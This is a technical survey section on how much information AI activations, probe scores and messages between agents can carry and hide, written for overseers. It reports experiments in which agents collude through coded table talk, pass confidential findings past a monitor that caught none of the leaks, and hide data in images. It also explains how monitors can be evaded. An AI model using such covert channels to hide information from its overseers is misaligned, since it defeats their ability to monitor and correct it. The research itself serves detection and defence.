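*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A receiver takes a positive h to mean that f₁ is active and a negative h to mean that f₂ is. This method fails only when both features are active, because they cancel out. If each feature is independently active one time in ten, the method accounts for 89% of each feature's variance, and at one time in a hundred it accounts for 99%. The best linear method accounts for at most 50%.

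This does not break the information limits of the earlier sections. Sparse features fit into a small space because they contain little information. When each feature is active one time in ten, the two together have only 0.94 bits of entropy, and h retains 0.86 bits.

For the same reason, the number of features that fit in a layer depends on how rare they are. Elhage and colleagues noted that lower bounds from compressed sensing also limit superposition. If each feature is active with a fixed probability, the number of active features, k, grows in proportion to the total, n, and the number of features that fit grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. For features active once in a thousand inputs, the estimate of 2k ln(n/k) dimensions allows about 72 features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" which of their findings would carry over to real networks.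 A network may also store features this way simply because it makes better predictions, so superposition is not in itself a form of concealment.

### How many features a receiver can read

Storing a feature is useful only if something can read it. The simplest reader is a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the activations. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how many dimensions a layer needs for each of n features to have a linear probe that is accurate for every possible set of k active features. They proved that order k² log n dimensions are enough and that at least order (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary. Compressed sensing needs only order k log(n/k), so requiring linear probes increases the number of dimensions by roughly a factor of k.

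The upper bound comes from choosing directions at random. In enough dimensions, every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, so the total error stays below ε even if k active features all shift a reading the same way.

The lower bound is harder to prove because the designer may choose the probes separately from the feature directions. Garg and colleagues arrange each probe's response to each feature in an n × n grid, with values near 1 on the diagonal. With too few dimensions, any large enough group of features must include a pair that interfere strongly. A theorem about graphs then shows that there are enough such pairs for some probe to respond strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those push its reading in the same direction, and if they are all active at once, the reading is wrong. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe does not change this result. The ReLU in the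 two-feature example helped on average but still failed when both features were active.

Such unlucky combinations are rare. With random directions in m dimensions, two features typically overlap by about 1/√m. If k overlaps all have the same sign, they add up to about k/√m. If their signs vary at random, they mostly cancel and add up to only about √k/√m. To keep the error within a fixed tolerance, m has to grow with k² in the worst case but only with k in the usual case. Vompa proved that for any fixed set of k active features and random directions, order k log n dimensions are enough for all the linear readings to be accurate with high probability. Fewer may also be enough. In simulations with 40,000 trials per setting, a refined version of the estimate closely matched the actual failure rate when failures were rare.

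The table applies these formulas to ten active features, each with the value 1. Readings must be within ½ of the true value, and there is no noise. Both linear rows allow a 1% chance of failure. In the last row, this is the chance of drawing an unsuitable set of directions.

| How the receiver reads the features | Dimensions for 10,000 features | Dimensions for 1,000,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising ‖z‖₁ | about 138 | about 230 |
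| Linear probes, for a typical set of ten | about 1,160 | about 1,530 |
| Linear probes, for every set of ten | about 18,400 | about 25,800 |

For 10,000 features, the worst-case guarantee requires more dimensions than there are features, so the designer would do better to give each feature its own dimension. For a million features, it requires only 40% more dimensions than for 10,000, which is far fewer than one per feature.

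The figures for typical sets are the better guide for an overseer estimating hidden capacity, because a sender needs only most combinations to work and can avoid those that a receiver would misread. The worst-case figures matter more to someone designing a monitor whose probes must be right on every input.

### Linear and iterative decoders

The large difference between the first two rows of the table comes from the decoder. A linear probe estimates each feature once and does nothing to remove interference. An iterative decoder uses its earlier estimates to remove interference. Matching pursuit, for example, finds the feature that responds most strongly, subtracts its contribution from the activations, and repeats the search on what remains. Iterative hard thresholding corrects the estimates of all features at each step and then keeps only the k largest.

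Vompa compared these approaches on two real models using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a set of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few of them (at most 32 here). Vompa replaced a layer's activations with the rewritten version and measured how much the model's prediction error rose.

On the language model Qwen3-4B, the error rose by 0.100 with a one-step decoder and by 0.041 with 32 steps of matching pursuit. With iterative hard thresholding, it rose by 0.098 after 4 steps but got worse with more, reaching 0.132 after 16. On the image model CLIP, both iterative methods did much better than the one-step decoder, with rises of about 0.02 to 0.03 compared with 0.056. Vompa attributes the difference to the language model's activations, in which a few features are far stronger than the rest. Matching pursuit removes the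 strong ones first, but 32 steps of it take more than ten times as much computation as the one-step decoder.

These tests measure how well a decoder can reconstruct activations, and the features it finds need not be the ones the model itself uses. Still, they give an overseer a reason for caution about linear probes. Shi and colleagues warn that a low probe score does not show that a feature is absent, because a nonlinear decoder might still recover it. A receiving model could be such a decoder. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are able to carry out iterative recovery of this kind, but says that how far they actually do so is unknown. (Even a probe that works as intended can give away more than its label, a problem that a later section covers.)

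### Why precision and noise limit the bits

So far the measurements have mostly been exact real numbers, which in theory can hold any amount of information. A sender could encode a whole library in the decimal places of one number. Real channels prevent this because the receiver can distinguish only a limited number of values.

If each of m numbers lies between −R and R, and the receiver can tell two values apart only when they differ by at least δ, then according to Shi and colleagues the list can carry at most

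m log₂(1 + 2R/δ)

bits. A score between −1 and 1 with a resolution of 0.01 therefore carries at most log₂ 201, or 7.65, bits. This is the log₂ K ceiling again, with K counting the values that the receiver can distinguish.

When noise blurs the numbers, the limit depends on how strong the signal is in comparison. Suppose the receiver sees Y = X + Z, where the signal X has average power P (its mean square) and Z is independent Gaussian noise with power N. The mutual information is h(Y) − h(Z), where h is the version of entropy for continuous quantities. Among all distributions with a given power, the Gaussian has the largest h, equal to ½ log₂(2πe × power). The power of Y is P + N, so

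I(X;Y) ≤ ½ log₂(2πe(P + N)) − ½ log₂(2πeN) = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

One coordinate can carry up to ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. This formula goes back to Shannon's 1948 paper. At a ratio of 15, the capacity is ½ log₂ 16, or 2 bits, the same as four perfectly distinguishable levels. Extra power adds less and less capacity. A ratio of 1,000 gives about 5 bits and a ratio of a million gives about 10.

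The formula also gives a lower bound on the number of measurements compressed sensing needs. In *(1 + ε)-approximate Sparse Recovery*, Price and Woodruff (2011) treat each measurement as a noisy channel with signal-to-noise ratio ε, which carries on the order of ε bits when ε is small. Identifying the k active entries among n takes on the order of k log(n/k) bits, so the receiver needs at least on the order of (1/ε) k log(n/k) measurements. Identifying 10 active features among 10,000 takes 111 bits. Dividing that by the channel capacity gives a minimum of 56 measurements at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, 223 at a ratio of 1, and about 1,620 at a ratio of 0.1.

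Sparse vectors can also come close to this limit if the receiver has a good enough decoder. *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size* (2010) studies codes in which each message is the sum of a few terms from a shared dictionary, much like active features in superposition. It proves that these codes are reliable at any rate below the capacity of the Gaussian channel.

### A monitor that reads 8 of 64 coordinates

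Suppose one model passes another a vector of 64 coordinates with independent noise, and each coordinate has a signal-to-noise ratio of at most 15. Each coordinate then carries at most 2 bits, so the vector carries at most 128 bits. This limit covers both the vector's legitimate content and any payload the receiver is to recover alongside it.

A monitor that reads only 8 of the coordinates gets at most 16 bits. The other 56 can carry up to 112 bits, just enough in principle to identify 10 features out of 10,000, though reliable transmission that close to capacity would require coding over many vectors. A sender who knows which 8 coordinates the monitor reads can keep those looking ordinary and hide information only in the others.

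The least certain number in this calculation is the ratio of 15. Software can copy activations exactly, so there may be no physical noise. The vector's ordinary content acts as noise for a receiver who cannot predict it, but a receiver who has seen the same prompt may be able to subtract much of it. If each of the 64 numbers has 16 bits and the receiver can predict everything except the payload, the only firm limit is 64 × 16, or 1,024 bits. An overseer who wants a tighter limit has to impose it, for instance by rounding the numbers or adding noise, which a later section discusses.

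These theorems limit what the numbers can store and what a receiver could recover from them. They do not show that a model hides anything in such a vector or that a receiver knows the code. Compressed sensing assumes that the receiver has the matrix A from the start, but someone studying a trained network must estimate its feature directions from examples. Shi and colleagues point out that different sets of directions can explain the same activations, so an accurate reconstruction does not prove that the directions are correct. A receiver without the sender's code would face this problem, as would a monitor that read all 64 coordinates.

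## What scores and probe outputs reveal beyond their labels

A yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit. If a system instead reports the same judgement as a probability from 0.00 to 1.00, to two decimal places, there are 101 possible values, which can carry up to log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits. Some of the extra capacity is useful, because 0.55 and 0.98 both mean "yes" but with very different confidence. The rest can carry information unrelated to the question.

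Ordinary training can put extra information into scores even when no one intends to hide anything. Researchers have studied this most closely in concept bottleneck models, which have two parts. The first part takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and gives a score between 0 and 1 for each concept on a list written by people, such as "black wings". The second part, called the head, predicts the species from those scores alone. A person can check the scores and correct any that are wrong. The design assumes that each score reflects only its own concept. Researchers call it leakage when a score also carries other information.

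### How a concept score comes to carry the answer

Developers often train both parts together, by minimising

λ × (concept error) + (answer error)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give a small example with two yes-or-no concepts, where the right answer is "yes" if at least one concept is present.

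When concept 1 is absent, the concept error pushes its score towards 0, but the effect of the answer error depends on concept 2. If concept 2 is present, the right answer is "yes", and a higher score for concept 1 makes the head more confident of "yes", so the answer error pushes the score up. If concept 2 is absent too, the right answer is "no", and the answer error pushes the score down. The score might settle at 0.04 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Both values round to "absent", so the model's concept accuracy is still perfect, but anyone who sees the exact score can tell whether concept 2 is present, and therefore what the answer is.

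In the models that Parisini and colleagues trained, the scores for concept 1 already varied with concept 2 and with the answer when λ was 1. When λ was 0.01, the distribution of these scores looked more like that of the answer than that of the concept. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and when λ was above about 10, the models either predicted the answer less well or leaked more.

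Leakage helps a model more when the named concepts omit something the answer depends on. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts that doctors can read from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. In training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour-grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then overwrite that information too, and the recommendation could change for no medical reason.

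### Measuring the excess

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing each score with the true value of its concept. If c is the true value of concept i, ĉ is the model's score for it and y is the answer, the concept-to-label leakage is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y))

This is the extra information the score gives about the answer, as a share of the answer's entropy. Researchers usually report the average over all concepts.

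Suppose the two concepts in the example are independent and each is present half the time. The answer then has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the true value of concept 1 reveals 0.31 bits of that. A score that takes the values 0.01, 0.04 and 0.99 reveals all 0.81 bits, so its CTL is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or 0.62.

Interconcept leakage measures how much more two scores reveal about each other than the true concepts do:

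ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

In the example, the true concepts are independent. If the score for concept 2 is exactly 0 or 1, the two scores share 0.5 bits of information and the ICL is 0.41.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a different measure, I(y;ĉ|c), the information that all the scores together give about the answer once the true concepts are known. They estimate it by training one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores, then comparing their errors. In the two-concept example this measure is zero because the true concepts already determine the answer, even though someone who sees only the score for concept 1 learns much more than its name suggests. An overseer should therefore choose the measure that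 matches what the receiver already knows.

Accuracy does not reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that differed only in λ and that both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When they replaced the scores with the true concept values, one model was as accurate as a head trained on true values. The other fell 67 percentage points short, because its head relied on information that only the scores contained. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

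### Leakage by architecture

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage in four architectures that sorted pictures of fictional robots into two types. The models used 12 concepts describing body parts. The test pictures included foot shapes that the training pictures lacked.

| Architecture | What represents each concept | CTL | ICL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
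| Standard model | One score | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6% |
| CEM | A learned vector | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8% |
| ProbCBM | A random variable with a learned distribution | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1% |
| ECBM | A prediction from a shared encoding of the image | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0% |

The leakage figures come from a single training run per architecture, so small differences between them mean little, while the accuracies are averages over ten runs. Because there are only two types of robot, the answer has at most 1 bit of entropy, so a CTL of 0.108 means at most 0.11 extra bits per concept on average, far below the 5.66 bits of extra room in a two-decimal score. But CTL counts only information about the answer, and a score could carry other information too.

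ECBM shows another weakness of the measure. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that the model's CTL is close to zero because it predicts the answer directly from the image instead of from its concepts. So its concept predictions look clean even though they do not constrain the answer.

A model's vectors can also contain information that the model makes little use of. A probe trained on robots with the new foot shapes could tell from CEM's vectors, with 99% accuracy, whether the feet were pointed or flat. Probes trained only on the familiar shapes were 30% to 90% accurate, and CEM's own head made little use of the information. A receiver with the right examples could therefore extract more from the vectors than CEM's own head does.

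*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on three image datasets. The models that passed hard (yes-or-no) concept values to the head had almost no CTL, while those that passed soft (continuous) values always had more, especially on the two datasets whose concepts were least informative about the answer.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. Shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the answer, so any accuracy above chance is leakage. The paper's own model, which accounts for dependencies between concepts, showed no sign of leakage.

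### The missing bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the training objective. The objective requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but it doesn't stop the score from containing other information too. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

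Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that score Zⱼ carries about the input X beyond its concept Cⱼ. For a yes-or-no concept, they set a target of +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", add Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 to the score, and penalise the squared distance between the score and its target. The noise limits how much information small deviations from the target can carry. If the score before noise typically differs from its target by 0.3, the noisy-channel formula of the previous section allows at most ½ log₂ 1.09, or about 0.06, extra bits. If a deployed system reported the score without the noise, this limit would no longer hold and small deviations would become readable again.

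To test the remedy, Almudévar and colleagues used a concept list that deliberately omitted some properties that help predict the answer. They measured how much the scores revealed about those properties beyond what the true concepts did, as a share of each property's entropy. The table compares the standard model with the minimal model at its strongest penalty.

| Dataset | Leaked, standard | Leaked, minimal | Answer accuracy, standard | Answer accuracy, minimal |
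|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The remedy worked completely on the two simplest datasets and hardly at all on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy is not a defect, because that accuracy came from information the concepts were never meant to carry.

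A weaker penalty can give a misleading result. At the weakest setting on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell to 2.5% but accuracy stayed at 100%. Models that passed only hard concept values to the head reached about 30% accuracy, so the scores probably still carried the answer itself, which the leakage measure does not test for.

The standard models' scores also leaked properties irrelevant to the answer, revealing 7.4% of such a property on MPI3D and 20.6% on Shapes3D. The minimal model removed this leakage at every setting.

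Alshami and colleagues' minimal model recognised only 72% of concepts correctly on the bird dataset, compared with 95% for the standard model. Almudévar and colleagues had found almost no loss with the same remedy. The result probably depends heavily on tuning.

### What hard labels gain and cost

Rounding each score to yes or no is a simpler remedy. It brings the ceiling back to 1 bit per concept, whatever the training did. The cost depends on how much of the model's accuracy came from leakage. Alshami and colleagues found the following ranges across three models of each kind:

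| Dataset | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72–73% | 70–74% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A model given the true value of every concept reached only about 12% accuracy, so most of the soft models' accuracy must have come from information that the concept labels do not contain. On CUB, where 112 concepts describe 200 species, using hard values barely reduced accuracy.

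Skirzyński and colleagues tested the effect of rounding concept scores in trained models. They replaced the scores with fixed values standing for the model's own yes-or-no answers, so no answer changed. In a model whose concept labels came from CLIP, an automated image-and-text system, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points on the affected pictures. Replacing the scores with the true answers lowered it by 14.7 points. A standard model with concepts of the kind human annotators would list lost no accuracy, because its head had learned from true yes-or-no values. Developers who want to pass on only hard labels should therefore train the head on hard labels too.

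Hard labels also discard useful detail and give the head no way to allow for an uncertain concept, as *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out. They can still leak information, though less, as Makonnen and colleagues note. For example, a detector might make a particular mistake more often when the answer is "yes". The one-bit ceiling applies to each label separately, so 112 yes-or-no concepts could together carry up to 112 bits.

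*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and an accurate model therefore needs some leakage. On this view, leakage is benign if people can still improve the model's answer by correcting its concepts, and developers can encourage this by training the model to answer well when all its concepts have been corrected. This standard is reasonable for a diagnostic tool but less reassuring for an overseer who wants to know what a channel carries, because nobody has reviewed the leaked information, even if it improves the answer.

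### Do probes on language models leak in the same way?

A probe that checks a language model for a property such as deception is much like the first part of a concept bottleneck model. It turns a large set of activations into a continuous score for a property people have named, and its training rewards it for predicting that property but not for keeping other information out of the score.

Interference between features, described in the previous section, also affects a linear probe's score. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and random feature directions, another active feature of the same strength would typically shift the score by about 1/64, or 0.016, enough to show in the second decimal place. With many features active, a reader usually could not tell which one caused the shift, though a reader who already knew most of the context might.

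The main difference is that developers usually train a probe separately, after the language model is finished. Training then doesn't push the score to help whoever receives it, which removes the mechanism in the two-concept example. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a similar arrangement, which it calls a "zero-leakage protocol", by training the concept detectors before the heads. The model still reached 72% accuracy on the bird dataset using 16 concepts. The protocol's name claims too much, because separate training removes the incentive to leak, but a head that learns from continuous scores can still use whatever else they contain. Almudévar and colleagues found irrelevant properties in concept scores, which suggests that some information remains even when it serves no purpose, although those models were trained jointly.

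The incentive returns if developers train the language model against the probe's score, or train the probe together with a second model that acts on that score. Leakage matters more when the score goes to another AI agent than when only the overseer sees it.

Skirzyński and colleagues identify a closer parallel in what they call typed decision models, in which a language model answers fixed questions by choosing from a list of options and gives a probability for each option. A rule then turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an agent may take its next action. The researchers treat such a system as a concept bottleneck model in which the questions are the concepts. With three options, reporting the probabilities to two decimal places instead of only the choice raises the most information an answer can carry from 1.58 bits to 12.3, because three two-decimal probabilities that add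 up to 1.00 can take 5,151 combinations. However, they measured leakage only in image models.

We have not found a study that directly measures how much the scores of language-model probes reveal beyond their labels, though one may exist. Two papers address related questions. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tests whether probes can recover patients' recorded race from a language model's internal representations. This shows what the representations contain, but not what a score for some other property would reveal. *The Model's Tell* (2026) trains probes to detect attempts to extract confidential text from Gemma and Qwen models. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at about chance, which suggests that the original probes had not simply memorised examples, but does not show what else their scores reveal.

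An overseer could use the method of Makonnen and colleagues to test directly whether a probe's score leaks other information. The overseer would pick a property that the probe is not meant to report, such as the topic of a conversation, and train two classifiers to predict it, one from the probe's true label and the other from both the label and the exact score. If the second classifier did better on new examples, the score would be leaking information about that property. Unlike the 6.66-bit ceiling, which applies to all properties, this test would cover only those the overseer thought to check.

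## How much current models have been measured to hide

The limits in the earlier sections describe how much a capable sender could hide. How much language models actually hide depends on why they would hide anything. In some experiments, researchers ask a model to hide a message. In others, nobody asks, but training rewards the model for hiding information. In a few, the model is neither asked nor trained to hide anything, but the task goes better if one agent passes a secret to another. A model that can hide information on request might never do so otherwise, so results from one kind of experiment may not apply to the others.

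### Hiding on request

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) tested whether leading models could hide short messages in ordinary text, with and without a ready-made encoding scheme. Under ordinary conditions, the models could not do this without a monitor noticing. They could succeed when they could plan in a scratchpad that the monitor did not read and agree on a scheme beforehand.

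*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a blackjack experiment, covered in the press in September 2026, in which the agents had that kind of help. Four agents played eight hands together. The researchers told two of them to collude and let them agree on a code in private before the game. One of the pair counted cards and signalled the count through ordinary table talk, and the other used the signals to decide how much to bet. The researchers ran 20 of these games, each with a new code, and 20 without collusion.

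The agents invented the code themselves, but only after the researchers had assigned them their roles and given them a private channel. Some of the coverage gave a different impression. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ИИ-агенты изобрели тайный язык для карточного сговора — и обманули систему слежения*, an article on a Russian technology site, wrote that the agents developed the code spontaneously.

Monitors that read the table talk did badly. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that a Claude Sonnet 5 monitor told to look for suspicious behaviour flagged every game, including the honest ones. Rose and colleagues also gave a Claude Sonnet monitor examples of collusion from a different task, and it caught 11 of the 20 colluding games.

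Probes on the agents' activations did much better. For each of four open-weight models, the best method of combining probe scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding game gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance. These figures somewhat overstate how well an overseer would do, because the best method varied across models and tasks, and an overseer would have to choose one in advance.

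The blackjack payload is hard to state in bits because Rose and colleagues measured success by how closely the partner's bets followed the card count. If the table talk only signaled whether to raise the bet, it carried at most 1 bit per hand, or 8 bits per game, though a finer signal would have carried more.

In all these tests, the models had to hide the message through their own choice of words, but agents with programming tools may not have to. Rose and colleagues cite work by Rippin and colleagues (2026) showing that language models can implement secure steganography when they have a coding environment and a way to coordinate. For such agents, the full-entropy estimates given earlier are the right ones to use, even if the same models hide very little unaided.

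### Data hidden in shared images

Agents can also exchange pictures. *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?*, by Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang, examines agents that use the same image encoder, a network that compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers. A matching decoder turns the grid back into a picture. The researchers hid data by slightly changing some of the numbers, then tested whether a receiver who got only the finished picture could recover the data by encoding it again. The study measures what the channel can carry, but not whether a model would use it, because no agent chose to hide anything.

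At one strength setting, the receiver read more than 97% of the hidden bits correctly. If 3% of the bits flip at random, each carries 1 − H(0.03, 0.97), or about 0.81, bits of information. With stronger changes, the data also survived JPEG compression, screenshots and the downscaling that social media sites apply. When the sender and receiver used different but compatible versions of one encoder, the receiver read 99% to 100% of the bits correctly.

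These success rates are for each hidden bit, so the total hidden in a picture depends on how many of the encoder's numbers carry a bit. Encoders of the kind tested turn a 256 × 256 pixel picture into 4,096 numbers. If 100 of those each carried a bit with 97% accuracy, the picture would hold about 81 bits of hidden information, close to the 90-bit limit for the 60-token summary discussed earlier.

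In *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?*, detection depended almost entirely on what the monitor could see. Monitors that examined only the pixels reached an AUROC of 0.61, while those that could compare the picture with a reference version reached 1.00. If the sender generated the picture, however, the overseer may have no unaltered version to compare it with.

### Hiding under training pressure

Hiding can also develop because training rewards it. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, produced covert cooperation between models in two ways. The first updated the models' weights. In the second, the weights stayed fixed while separate learner models studied labelled results and rewrote the agents' instructions. Rose and colleagues describe the resulting codes as simple and attribute them to badly specified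 incentives.

McCarthy and colleagues (2025) found that when training penalised certain strings in models' written reasoning, the models learned to replace them with others and went on solving the task in the same way. An overseer who trains a model against a monitor may therefore teach it to hide things from that monitor.

Training that does not target the monitor may also make hiding easier. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. They call this control an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor. A model would need it to hide a message, but could have it without hiding anything.

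### Hiding against instructions

The most detailed measurements come from Dineen and colleagues, who told the sender to keep a secret but rewarded both agents if the receiver guessed it. The agents had no code, no shared history and no private channel for agreeing on a code, and their weights stayed fixed. After each round they learned only whether the guess was right.

In the simpler version, the sender saw one of four secret values and chose one of four sentences, all accurate summaries of the same public report. The receiver then guessed the value. With four equally likely secrets, a message can carry at most 2 bits, and random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The researchers tested nine pairings of models, with 15 games of 24 rounds each and no monitor. Six pairings scored above chance. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles, the receiver was right 95% of the time.

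Accuracy also depended on which model sent the messages and which read them. Sol could learn to read messages from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, but when the two swapped roles, accuracy stayed at chance because Sonnet made the same guess in every final test. To check that the agents were learning from feedback, the researchers continued each of a set of Sol games from round eight twice, once with feedback and once without. Final accuracy was about 29 percentage points higher with feedback.

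The harder version was closer to real work. The sender acted for a security provider and knew which of four network connections was malicious. It wrote its own summary of a fixed public report for a receiver at another company, and the receiver then chose a connection to block. The sender was told to keep its finding confidential and to include only what the report supported. A monitor read the report and each proposed summary, and was told to block unsupported content, apparent disclosures and coded messages. Sol served as both receiver and monitor. Each sender played ten games of 60 rounds.

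| Sender | Receiver's final accuracy | Final updates delivered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

The monitor approved every final update from Sol and Terra, so it detected none of the leaks in those tests. Sonnet's accuracy is below chance because rejected updates count as failures. The monitor approved most of Luna's updates, but they gave the receiver no information about the secret. Opus passed the secret in three out of ten games, which isn't apparent from its average.

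Several controls confirm that the information was in the wording. When the researchers replaced an update from Sol with one written for a different finding, the receiver followed the replacement in all 160 tests. When they removed the receiver's history but kept the same updates, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 26.2%. (A later section uses this kind of comparison to define a measure called the steganographic gap.) The latest eight rounds of history alone were enough for 95.6% accuracy.

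The channel also worked without false statements or obvious codes. Reviewers found 228 final updates from Sol and Terra that added nothing to the public report and did not spell out the answer in initial letters. The receiver identified the finding in 220 of these with its history and in 63 without it. In one Opus game the code was cruder, and a receiver with no history identified 13 of 16 findings from the text alone.

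The monitor in these games judged each update separately and had no access to the agents' histories. A monitor that kept a record of earlier messages and outcomes might have learned the code along with the receiver. The researchers also tried rewriting the updates, which weakened the channel but didn't reliably prevent it, as a later section explains.

The scoring rewarded the agents for passing the secret, which directly conflicted with the instruction to keep it. The experiment does not show what they would do without that reward, so it would be too strong to call this hiding spontaneous. But the conflict is realistic, since companies often want agents to succeed at a joint task while keeping some information from each other.

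Rose and colleagues also tested their probes on other researchers' environments, where agents colluded without being told to. Probes trained on instructed collusion worked only partly there. In one of these environments, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. This suggests that overseers who rely on transcripts can miss collusion, but it is weak evidence of hidden messages, because agents can sometimes coordinate by responding to the same situation in the same way.

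### From accuracy to bits

A success rate can be converted into bits with Fano's inequality. If K secrets are equally likely and the receiver guesses wrongly a fraction e of the time, then the guess Ŝ reveals at least

I(S;Ŝ) ≥ log₂ K − H(e, 1−e) − e log₂(K−1)

bits about the secret S. With four secrets, 95% accuracy means at least 1.63 bits per message and 98.8% means at least 1.88. At 25%, the bound is zero. These figures treat the measured accuracy as exact, although it comes from a limited number of tests.

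| Experiment | Request to hide | Shared beforehand | Payload received | Monitor's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dineen and colleagues, choosing a sentence (Sol) | No, told to keep the secret | No code or history | 1.63 to 2 bits per message | No monitor |
| Dineen and colleagues, writing updates (Sol) | No, told to keep the secret | No code or history | 1.88 to 2 bits per message | Blocked no final updates |
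| Rose and colleagues, blackjack | Yes | A code agreed in private | Not measured in bits | Caught 11 of 20 games, using examples |
| Ge-Wang and colleagues, images | Researchers hid the data | The same or a compatible encoder | About 0.81 bits per hidden bit | AUROC 0.61 from pixels alone |

The maximum was 2 bits because the experiment had only four secrets. A written update probably has room for much more, and these games don't show whether Sol could have passed 5 or 10 bits in one. An overseer should therefore treat 1.88 bits as a lower bound on what such a pair can do.

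There is reason to expect improvised codes to start small, though, because the receiver needs more feedback to learn a larger code. Suppose the sender uses a fixed, arbitrary one-to-one code for K secrets, and the receiver starts with no information about which code it is. There are K! possible codes, so the receiver needs log₂(K!) bits to identify the right one, and each round of feedback provides at most 1 bit. Four secrets require at least 5 rounds, 16 require at least 45, and 256 (an 8-bit payload) require at least 1,684.

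Shared expectations can shorten this process. Dineen and colleagues found that when the messages were about the weather, separate copies of Sol already agreed on which sentence should stand for which value. When the sender followed that assignment, a new receiver identified every value before any practice. When the researchers chose a conflicting assignment, the receiver got every value wrong at first but corrected itself by round eight. For some topics, shared training can therefore replace an agreed code. When the messages were about inspections, shared expectations gave no clear advantage over reasoning well from the feedback.

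The receiver's accuracy can also understate how much a message contains. Dineen and colleagues separate the two with a second quantity,

V = (1/K) Σₘ maxₛ q(m|s)

where q(m|s) is the probability that the sender uses message m for secret s. V is the accuracy of an ideal receiver who knows the sender's habits exactly. If a sender uses a different message for each secret from the start, V is 1 even while the actual receiver is still guessing. In the sentence-choice games, a code worked out from the final rounds decoded the messages of round four better than the receiver had at the time. Someone who kept those early messages might therefore be able to extract the secret later.

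### Indirect evidence from newer models

The GPT-5.6 models are no longer the newest, and the evidence on their successors is less direct. UK AISI has found that AI agents are becoming harder to monitor. In the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the changes came faster than they expected.

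One of AISI's tests asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Leaving content out keeps it from the monitor, but it is easier than hiding a message because no receiver has to recover anything, and there is no hidden message whose size can be measured. AISI limits the result to models explicitly told to omit content and gives no figure for how often models do so in ordinary use.

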